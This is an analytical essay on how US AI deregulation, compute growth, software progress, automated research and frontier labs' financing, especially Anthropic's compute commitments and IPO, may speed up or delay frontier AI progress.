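# What sets the pace of frontier AI development: company power, government policy and the effect of deregulation

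## Who builds frontier AI, and what was deregulated

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains them. These models learn from vast amounts of text, code and other data, and can then write, program, do mathematics or carry out long tasks on a computer. Several labs are openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work. Definitions of AGI vary widely, so a forecast of when it will arrive means little unless the forecaster defines it.

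Since January 2025 the US federal government has been removing rules on AI and trying to stop the states from making their own. Officials have argued that lighter rules let American companies move faster. If they are right, deregulation may bring AGI closer. Judging whether it does requires knowing who builds the models, how their progress is measured, and which rules were removed.

### The companies at the frontier

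Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute, the total number of calculations involved. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year. At that pace, the successor to a $100 million training run costs about $1.2 billion two years later. These rising costs largely explain why so few companies compete.

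Compute alone does not determine who leads. The largest training run Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 was for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5×10^26 operations. Yet when Grok 4 came out in July 2025, it scored no higher than a model OpenAI had released three months earlier.

That comparison rests on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models score near 100%. Epoch therefore compares models tested on several of the same benchmarks, estimates how hard each benchmark is, and places every model on one scale. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and only the difference between two models' scores, or the slope of the best score over time, is meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points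 corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" reported by the evaluation group METR. The time horizon measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete.

The first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, appeared in September 2024. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since then. Epoch AI found that the frontier among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year.

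The index has limits that matter for arguments about policy. Epoch acknowledges that labs can tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch also dates each model by its release, so the index leaves out models that labs use only internally. No ECI score corresponds to AGI, so the index can help show how fast the frontier is moving but not how far it is from AGI.

Three companies made all 23 of the models that Epoch AI lists as setting a record for their type, reasoning or non-reasoning, between March 2023 and June 2026. OpenAI made 14, Google DeepMind five and Anthropic four. The best model from any other company by mid-August 2026 was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 157.3 in July, a level OpenAI had passed in March. Models from Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta scored a point or two lower. The leaders have since released newer models, and in November Epoch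 AI's *Our latest work* featured a test of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's own tasks. All three record-setting labs are American or American-owned, so US policy applies to all of them.

### Four kinds of rule

Deregulation means removing or blocking legal duties on AI developers or on what they need to build. Subsidies and tax cuts are state support rather than deregulation, though politicians often announce both together. The same word covers four kinds of rule, which affect frontier AI development in quite different ways.

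Rules on developing models apply while a company is training them. A government might require reports on a training run, require security for the finished model, or cap the compute used. Such rules affect the research directly, but how much they slow it depends on the requirement. A compute cap could stop a project, while filing a report takes some staff time.

Rules on releasing models can require tests or permission before launch and impose liability for what customers later do. A lab that cannot release a model loses revenue and user feedback, but its researchers can still use the model to build the next one. Because the ECI uses release dates, a strict release rule would flatten the measured frontier even if training never slowed.

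Rules on physical inputs (power, land and chips) can limit how quickly training compute grows. They include environmental review, zoning, grid connection requirements and trade controls.

Rules on using AI restrict what an employer, a hospital or a child can do with a finished product. They affect frontier development mostly through sales, because customers who are allowed to do less with a model pay less for it, and the lab then has less to spend on training.

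### Federal policy from 2023 to 2026

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30, 2023. Much of it set tasks for federal agencies, such as writing guidelines for testing. Section 4.2 affected frontier labs most directly. In it, Biden directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defense, to make companies report their current and planned training of powerful models. They also had to report who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model.

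Until Commerce chose its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running constantly at that speed would take a million seconds, about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Grok 4's training run used only about five times the 10^26 threshold, so the order was aimed at the largest models.

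In the terms above, section 4.2 was a light rule on development, because a company that filed its reports could train a model of any size without asking permission. Until federal testing guidance existed, the section did not require labs to run new tests, but they had to disclose the results of relevant tests they had already run.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, according to *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* in the legal database Counsel Stack. Three days later he signed a second order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025). It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American AI dominance. It also gave them 180 days to write an action plan.

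The White House published that plan on July 23, 2025, and the policy archive AGORA holds a copy as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). In it, the White House said Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", objecting more to what might follow than to the reports themselves. It told agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when handing out AI-related money. It went further on physical inputs, saying that environmental permitting and other regulations made it "almost impossible" to build data centers, chip factories and power plants at the necessary speed. Its remedies included exemptions from detailed environmental review for data centers, federal land to put them on, and quicker grid connections for reliable power sources.

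Two parts of the plan complicate the idea that deregulation speeds up frontier AI. First, the White House wrote that the bottleneck was not necessarily the availability of models but the slowness of large organizations to adopt them. Loosening rules for hospitals or banks may well help with adoption, but it does little directly for the next training run. Second, the plan also added controls. The official summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, includes stronger enforcement of export controls on AI computing. Time reported that Trump signed three orders on the day of the launch: one sped up permits, another promoted AI exports, and the third barred federal agencies from buying AI with "partisan bias", a new condition on companies that sell to the government.

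State law was harder to remove. In the summer of 2025, the Senate defeated a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation, according to *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Trump then issued an executive order on December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" ones. States on the list stood to lose some federal broadband money. The order used lawsuits and funding pressure to attempt preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law or action, but it did not itself void any state law.

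Only Congress could make the override of state AI laws general, and on March 20, 2026 the White House set out how it should do so in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The framework separates rules on development, release, use and physical inputs more carefully than the administration's speeches do. It would bar states from regulating AI development at all. On release, states could not penalize a developer for a third party's unlawful conduct with its model. On use, they could not unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be legal without it, though they could still enforce general laws on fraud and child protection. For physical inputs, the White House wanted faster federal permits but left zoning to the states, which lets them keep much of the power to decide where data centers go. The framework also asked Congress not to create a new federal body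 to regulate AI. Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) that a lack of consensus could doom the effort.

In June 2026 the same administration moved back toward federal gatekeeping, with an order that sought government access to top models before their release. The scholar Alondra Nelson had already described its approach as "not the absence of AI regulation but its rearrangement" (quoted in Hendrix and Lennett, *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That seems about right, since the federal deregulation of January 2025 mainly removed a duty to report for frontier labs.

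### The claim, and what would test it

Officials have argued strongly for deregulation. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (CIO Dive). He also promised, "We have to cut red tape and we will" (Adamson and Madhani, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*, 2025). Trump wrote in the December 2025 order that to win the race, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". In the same order, he credited his earlier changes with helping to bring in trillions of dollars of investment.

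Deregulation has serious arguments in its favor. Fifty sets of state rules cost more to follow than one, and the cost burdens small firms most. Slow permitting delays the data centers that larger training runs need. Even a light rule can do harm if investors, who commit money years ahead, expect it to lead to a heavy one. This is the best argument for revoking an order that required so little.

Still, most of these statements are about American leadership, which is a position relative to rivals. If China slowed down, the United States could widen its lead without the frontier moving any faster. The argument about small firms also applies less directly to the frontier, where three large developers have set every record. These points don't make the officials wrong, but a claim about when AGI will arrive needs further evidence.

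Testing the claim would require comparing the progress that happened with the progress that would have happened had the rules stayed, which nobody can observe. Comparing the trend before and after January 2025 is not enough, because the labs were also changing their methods and raising their spending. Deregulation can also take years to have an effect. Epoch estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so easier permitting in late 2025 would add little computing capacity on that scale before late 2027.

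A speedup can be a one-off shift in dates or a lasting change in the rate of progress. If a rule makes every release two months late, models still arrive at the same intervals, so abolishing it makes every later milestone arrive the same two months earlier. With a faster rate of progress, the gain grows with the distance to the milestone. If the frontier moves faster by a fraction g, a milestone that was T months away arrives T × g/(1+g) months sooner. The table compares a two-month shift with a 10% faster rate, starting from the current 14 ECI points a year. The two months and the 10% are invented for illustration.

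| Distance to the milestone at the current rate | Gain from a one-off shift | Gain from a 10% faster rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (14 points) | 2 months | 1.1 months |
| 2 years (28 points) | 2 months | 2.2 months |
| 5 years (70 points) | 2 months | 5.5 months |

A two-month delay and a 10% change in the rate of progress have the same effect if AGI is 22 months away. The delay matters more if you expect AGI sooner than that, and the rate matters more if you expect it in the 2030s. Ending a reporting duty or a pre-release test seems to cause a one-off change. Rules on power, land and chips are more likely to have a lasting effect, because they can change how fast compute grows each year.

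The effect of a one-time shift in timing can also change. Chip production and construction continue while a lab waits, so a lab that starts its next training run two months late may have better hardware and recover some of the time. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, can have the opposite effect. If it makes progress faster, a two-month delay can mean a larger loss of capability at any given date, even if the delay itself doesn't grow. Two months of progress is 2.3 ECI points at a rate of 14 points a year, and 4.7 at twice that rate.

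## The inputs to AI progress, and how to turn a policy into months

The two-month delay and the 10% faster rate were placeholders. To replace them with estimates for an actual policy, you need to know what goes into a frontier model, how fast each input is growing, and what happens to progress when one of them runs short.

A lab needs chips, power to run them, money to pay for both, data, researchers, and software (the algorithms and training methods). Chips, power and money determine its training compute. Software progress comes from researchers, better data and the computing time that researchers use for experiments. To a first approximation, training compute and the gain from software progress multiply, and their product is called effective compute. For example, if a lab uses twice as many chips and its software improves enough to reach the same result with half the compute, its effective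 compute quadruples.

### How fast the inputs grow

Training compute grows fivefold a year because training costs rise 3.5-fold and chips get better. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, and multiplying the two rates gives 5.2. On a log scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the increase and better chips for the rest. A policy that changes how much companies can spend can therefore affect more of the growth than one that changes chip performance per dollar.

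The supply of chips has grown more slowly than the largest training runs. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. A lab can still make its biggest run five times bigger by giving it a larger share of the available chips or by training for longer, but it can't keep doing either indefinitely.

Figures for the other inputs are less complete. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects those that exist. Staff numbers at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Hardly anyone has estimated what labs spend on data. Most research compute goes to experiments. By one estimate, final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development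 compute in 2024.

### Why estimates of software progress vary so much

Nobody can measure software progress directly. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) defines it as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a result that took 10^25 operations last year takes 2×10^24 this year, software progress was fivefold.

The simplest way to measure it is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it, and see how quickly their training compute fell. There are usually only a handful of such models, so the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 200 million.

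A statistical model can use more of the data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, uses the equation C = k × ln(F) + b, where C is a model's capability score, F is the number of operations in its training, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the software. The paper estimates k from Meta's Llama models, because the different sizes within one Llama generation share the same data and algorithms, and finds an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

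That answer depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models have a k of 0.20, which gives fourfold progress a year, while the Llama 3.1 models have a k of 0.12, which gives twentyfold. A lower k means that extra compute adds less capability, so more of the improvement must come from software. Across the three Llama generations, the plausible range ran from no progress to fiftyfold a year.

Other estimates are no more precise. Those that Ho gathered have error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Labs rarely disclose their training compute, and tuning for benchmarks can make software progress look faster than it is. One of Ho's own earlier papers assumed that all labs had equally good software at any given date, and Parker Whitfill of MIT argued that correcting this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower. Even estimates that agree may measure different things. *The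 nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, points out that of three estimates of about three- to fourfold a year, two concern the cost of training a model and the third the cost of running one. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

Much of this progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), contrasting Llama 2, which was trained mostly on barely filtered web pages, with Alibaba's Qwen3, whose training data included vast amounts of synthetic math and code. An experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), supports Millidge at small scale. The experimenters trained models from scratch on combinations of public training recipes and public datasets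 from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold over the whole period, and newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

The experimenters warned against concluding that work on the models had hardly mattered. Much of that work kept training from breaking down as runs got bigger, so it let labs use more compute but didn't reduce the amount they needed. The experimenters also expected careful data selection to matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare. If data is as important as these results suggest, a rule on what a lab may train on could slow software progress even if it didn't restrict chips or researchers.

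### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace software progress to particular inventions. An earlier estimate had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach's team took a tiny modern language model with 3.6 million parameters (its adjustable numbers), replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well.

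Most of the components made little difference. A newer activation function, the step that transforms signals inside the network, gave a 1.17-fold gain, and newer schedules for adjusting the learning rate gave less than 5%. The gains also overlapped, so making four changes together gave only a 1.33-fold improvement, although multiplying their separate effects predicted 3.43-fold. Together, the experiments accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

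Much more of it appeared when the researchers varied the amount of compute. They compared transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with LSTMs, a kind of network that transformers replaced after 2017. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. Each increase in compute reduced the transformer's errors more than the LSTM's, so its advantage widened as the models grew.

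Gundlach and colleagues found one other scale-dependent change, in how labs divide a compute budget between model size and training data. Labs had followed a formula that favored model size. In 2022 they learned to increase both equally, an approach known as Chinchilla scaling, which reduced the compute needed at frontier scale nearly tenfold. Extrapolating to the frontier models of 2023, the researchers put the total efficiency gain since 2012 at 6,930-fold. Chinchilla scaling and the move to transformers accounted for 89% of it on a log scale.

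The extrapolation is the weak point. The researchers trained their models with less than 10^18 operations, and the LSTMs with less than 10^17, then extended the trends to 10^23, at least five orders of magnitude further. They later revised the total to 3,360-fold, but it ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when they varied the gap between the transformer and LSTM trends by 25% in either direction. They ran no experiments on data, and the period they studied did not include reasoning models. Ho noted that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

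I would still expect some of the effect to be real, because the advantage grew within the range that the researchers measured.

If so, a policy that slows the growth of compute also slows software progress, because labs get the largest efficiency gains only by training larger models. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research group Forethought, treats scale dependence as moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress would not work without also limiting compute.

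### Turning lost compute into lost time

Suppose a lab's compute grows by a factor of g each year, so that it has C × g^t after t years. A policy then multiplies the amount available by m, where m = 0.9 is a permanent 10% loss. The lab catches up with its old level after d years, when g^d = 1/m. Taking logarithms gives the shift in time:

shift in years = ln(m) / ln(g)

The result is negative for a delay and positive for a gain. At fivefold annual growth, ln(g) is 1.61. For a 10% loss, ln(m) is −0.105, so the delay is 0.065 years, or 24 days. The table also shows the shifts if training compute grew only as fast as chip sales, 2.5-fold a year.

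| Change in available compute | Shift at 5-fold yearly growth | Shift at 2.5-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% loss | 2 days later | 4 days later |
| 10% loss | 24 days later | 42 days later |
| 50% loss | 5 months later | 9 months later |
| 90% loss (a tenfold gap) | 1.4 years later | 2.5 years later |
| 10% gain | 22 days sooner | 38 days sooner |

The delays are short because fivefold growth a year is about 0.4% a day, so a lab soon makes up a small loss. When growth is slower, the same loss takes longer to make up.

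The formula leaves out software progress, and whether that matters depends on what causes software to improve. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models software progress as the result of experiments, which use compute. In the model, long-run software efficiency is proportional to compute raised to some power a, so effective compute is proportional to compute raised to the power 1 + a. A policy that multiplies compute by m then multiplies effective compute by m^(1+a), while yearly growth multiplies it by g^(1+a). The exponent cancels when you divide the logarithms, so a 10% loss of compute still causes a 24-day delay.

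If software improves at a rate that doesn't depend on compute, it helps the lab catch up. When software improves s-fold a year, the bottom of the fraction becomes ln(g) + ln(s). Losing 10% of its compute then delays the lab by two weeks if software improves threefold a year, and by ten days if it improves tenfold. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the ECI rises about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase in training compute, so losing 10% lowers it by 0.7 points, or 18 days of progress at the current 14 points a year. Estimates of software progress differ enormously, but they change the delay by a factor of only two or three.

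A policy that lowers the growth rate itself can cause a much longer delay. If compute growth fell from fivefold to fourfold a year, a milestone three years away would take about three and a half years (3 × ln(5)/ln(4)). Whitfill and colleagues applied the same reasoning to OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

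Those dates depend on old projections and on a model in which AI cannot accelerate research without more compute. The evidence for the model is reasonable but thin. Among Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, a single slope relating compute to time horizon explained 91% of the remaining variation, although the gains flattened somewhat at the largest sizes.

### Delays that the formula misses

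Complying with a rule often takes people's time rather than chips. For a company that minimizes its costs, economists estimate that losing 1% of an input reduces output by 1% times that input's share of spending. With salaries at a third of development costs, a rule that took 1% of researchers' time would reduce research effort by about a third of a percent. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort triples each year, so this would delay progress by about a day. The delay would be longer if the work fell on a few people the lab could not replace.

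If a lab had to stop all its work for 30 days while an agency decided whether to approve a model, it would lose 30 days however many chips it had. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is as bad as permanently losing 12% of the lab's compute. If only the release waits and research continues, later models are delayed much less.

Labs can also choose which work to cut when chips are short. Because final training runs use such a small share of research compute, a lab that lost 10% of its chips could protect its next flagship model and run fewer experiments instead. The delay would come later, through slower software progress. If the shortage is temporary, the lab makes up much of the delay once the missing chips arrive.

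### Why the scarcest input matters most

Multiplying the inputs makes sense when a lab can use more of one to make up for less of another. It cannot do that with chips and power, because chips don't run without electricity. Suppose a lab has enough chips for 100 units of compute but only enough power for 80. It can use only 80 units, however many more chips it buys. A permitting reform that gave it 30% more power would raise the power limit to 104 units, but the lab would still have only enough chips for 100. Its compute would rise by 25%, which equals about 51 days of growth if compute grows fivefold a year.

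When an input is already scarce, its share of the budget is a poor guide to how much losing some of it would matter. A lab might spend only 5% of its budget on electricity, but if it is already short of power and loses 10% of its supply, it has to switch off another 10% of its working chips. A cheap part or a single permit can also hold up a whole data center.

Removing a rule therefore speeds up progress only if the rule limits the scarcest input. Adding a rule can slow progress even if it limits a plentiful input, because a strict enough rule can make that input scarce. In the example, the lab could lose up to 20% of its chips without any effect on its compute, but any further loss would reduce it. So repealing a rule may achieve nothing even where a much tighter version would have caused a long delay. The scarcest input can also differ between labs and change over time, as companies spend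 money to relieve their worst shortage.

Researchers disagree about whether people or compute limit AI research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu got opposite answers from two models in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their baseline model, labs could readily substitute researchers for compute. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra researchers added little without extra compute. If the second result is right, a policy that helps labs hire more people would barely speed up frontier AI development unless the labs also got more chips.

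### If AI systems do the research

AI systems that could do the work of human researchers would make research labor much less scarce. Cunningham and colleagues examined whether progress could then become self-sustaining, with capabilities continuing to accelerate even if human staff and training compute stopped growing. In their calibration, 1% more research effort eventually makes software about 1% more efficient, which adds about 0.065 points to the ECI. One extra ECI point must therefore raise research effort by about 15% to produce the next.

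Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since early 2025. They base this on a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported over a period when the ECI of Anthropic's models rose by 16 points. They think fourfold is probably too high, but they expect the benefit of each point to grow as models improve. The staff survey dates from spring 2026, several model releases ago, so the 9% is weak evidence of how close labs are to the threshold now.

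Whether automated research would still be limited by compute depends on how algorithms and compute combine, and there are two simple possibilities. In the first, capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then help however little compute a lab has, so automated researchers could keep raising capabilities under a fixed limit on chips. In the second, capability equals T multiplied by whichever is smaller, A or T. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T. After that, the lab lacks the compute to use its better methods, and capability stays at T² until it gets more.

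Cunningham and colleagues say Gundlach's results show conclusively that the first version is wrong for progress so far. That seems too strong, given how much the results rely on extrapolation. They also say the past may mislead, since labs may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their compute kept growing. Under a lasting limit on compute, human or AI researchers would have more reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as some academic labs already do.

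Other inputs could become scarce instead. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an AI-driven acceleration but not stop it. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, argued that the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining it could hold back even millions of automated researchers.

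A compute policy could therefore shift progress by fewer months, or more, once AI does most of the research. If software could improve a hundredfold a year without extra compute, losing 10% of its chips would delay a lab by only about six days. But if better algorithms need bigger training runs, labs would have plenty of research labor and too few chips, and policies on chips and power would affect the pace of progress more than they do now.

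## Company money and the people who control it

Labs and cloud companies order chips, buildings and power long before they know whether the resulting models will earn enough to pay for them. Investors fund these orders because they expect revenue later. The added computing capacity is used to build better models, and customers pay to use them, which makes it easier to raise a larger sum for the next round. Higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute, so anything that speeds up or breaks this cycle could bring frontier advances forward or delay them by months.

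### How revenue becomes compute

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion in 2025 on capital assets, which are long-lived assets and here mostly data centers and chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). They plan to spend much more in 2026. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta.

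That adds up to as much as $740 billion, or 1.8 times the 2025 figure. Training costs have been rising faster, at 3.5 times a year. If a lab's costs keep growing faster than its backers' budgets, it eventually has to earn the difference itself.

The same four companies and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning their operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover their capital spending.

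Anthropic offers the most detailed view of the loop because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Rijo (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

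OpenAI filed for a listing confidentially, so outsiders have to estimate its revenue. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at an annual rate of $100 billion by July. Subtracting Anthropic's annual rate, which was about $46 billion in the second quarter and $68 billion in the third, leaves very roughly $30 billion to $55 billion for OpenAI.

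Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models, while $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers. Each dollar of computing brought in $2.08 of revenue in the second quarter, up from $0.40 in early 2025. Anthropic could therefore pay for its current research from sales, which few people expected of a frontier lab two years ago.

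Changes in revenue take time to affect computing capacity, though. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. In 2025, when its revenue was a small fraction of the current figure, it ordered much of the computing power it uses today. If a new restriction on using AI cut its sales this winter, its contracted capacity might not change until 2028.

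Anthropic currently has plenty of cash but has run short of computing capacity. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion by June 30, 2026, and still held $112.4 billion in cash and another $19.3 billion in short-term investments. When demand exceeded its capacity in the third quarter, it spent $5 billion on short-term compute at a much higher price than it pays under long contracts. Together with $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, that spending turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

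Short-term purchases like these mostly move existing chips from one customer to another, so they help the lab that pays the premium but add little to the world's supply of compute. State support that gives labs more cash would therefore do little to advance the frontier while chips and data centers are scarce.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

In August 2026 the best outside estimate, from The Information, was that Anthropic's compute agreements over the previous eleven months were worth up to $517 billion. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites this estimate as evidence that investors have bet on speed. In early November Anthropic disclosed in a filing that it had $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and a later version of its prospectus raised the total to $900.9 billion.

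| Supplier | Amount | When Anthropic can cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | $161.2 billion | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion through July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceX's AI division | Up to $120.5 billion | On 90 days' notice, from March 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion through April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
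| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion from November 2026 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |

About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in data center commitments is uncertain because it depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing, finished buildings and regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The total also excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments under deals with no fixed dollar amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

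Payments rise steeply after the first year. Of the $900.9 billion, about $70.7 billion falls due within 12 months of September 30, 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. The difference is about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030, or 1.7 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter sales. That target is plausible for a company whose revenue grew by 47% in that quarter alone, but Anthropic can't meet it if growth stops.

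The share offering covered only a small part of the bill. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026 at $83 a share and itself sold more than 956 million shares, raising about $79 billion before fees. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. The shares closed below the offer price on November 25. By December 4 they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). A falling share price doesn't reduce the money a company has already raised, but it makes raising more capital more expensive.

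### Why slowing down is costly

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are "take-or-pay", meaning Anthropic must pay for the capacity it promised to buy even if it uses less. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* describes the shortfall clause in the Amazon contract, which requires Anthropic to make up any gap between its spending and the agreed minimum.

Several suppliers also finance Anthropic on terms that reward growth. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments, each tied to a target for computing capacity. In April 2026, Google committed up to $40 billion, $30 billion of which depends on milestones, according to Fortune (2026). Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent for its chips.

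Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) found that interest on the notes is added to the debt each quarter instead of being paid. The rate is normally 9% a year, but UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports that it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement. Over five years, a dollar of rent would grow to $1.56 of debt at 9% and $1.90 at 13%, so slower sales would make the same chips more expensive.

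Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that capital on this scale will prevent the companies from slowing down, but they overlook what else a lab can do with its chips. If Anthropic stopped training for six months, it would still owe its suppliers, but it could use the idle chips to serve customers whose demand it couldn't meet in the third quarter. Its revenue might even rise at first. It would run into trouble later if rivals released better models and customers left while the payments continued. Because of these fixed commitments, lost sales would hurt a lab more than a pause in research would, and how quickly a pause leads to lost sales depends on whether competitors pause too.

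Debt can also spread the cost of a slowdown to companies that don't train models. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies borrow to build the capacity, and their lenders rely on Anthropic's promise to rent it.

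Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) describes a new company, financed by three banks and the investment firm Blackstone, that will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic fails to pay, the lenders can sell the chips, and Broadcom has promised to cover part of any shortfall. Broadcom's liability could reach about $43 billion. These protections make each loan safer, but Broadcom would have to pay just as it was losing what may be its largest computing customer.

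### Could the boom end in a bust?

Revenue is the obvious weak point in the loop. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who violated its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* suggests that these customers probably include rival labs training models on Claude's answers. If so, some of Anthropic's revenue comes from helping its competitors catch up.

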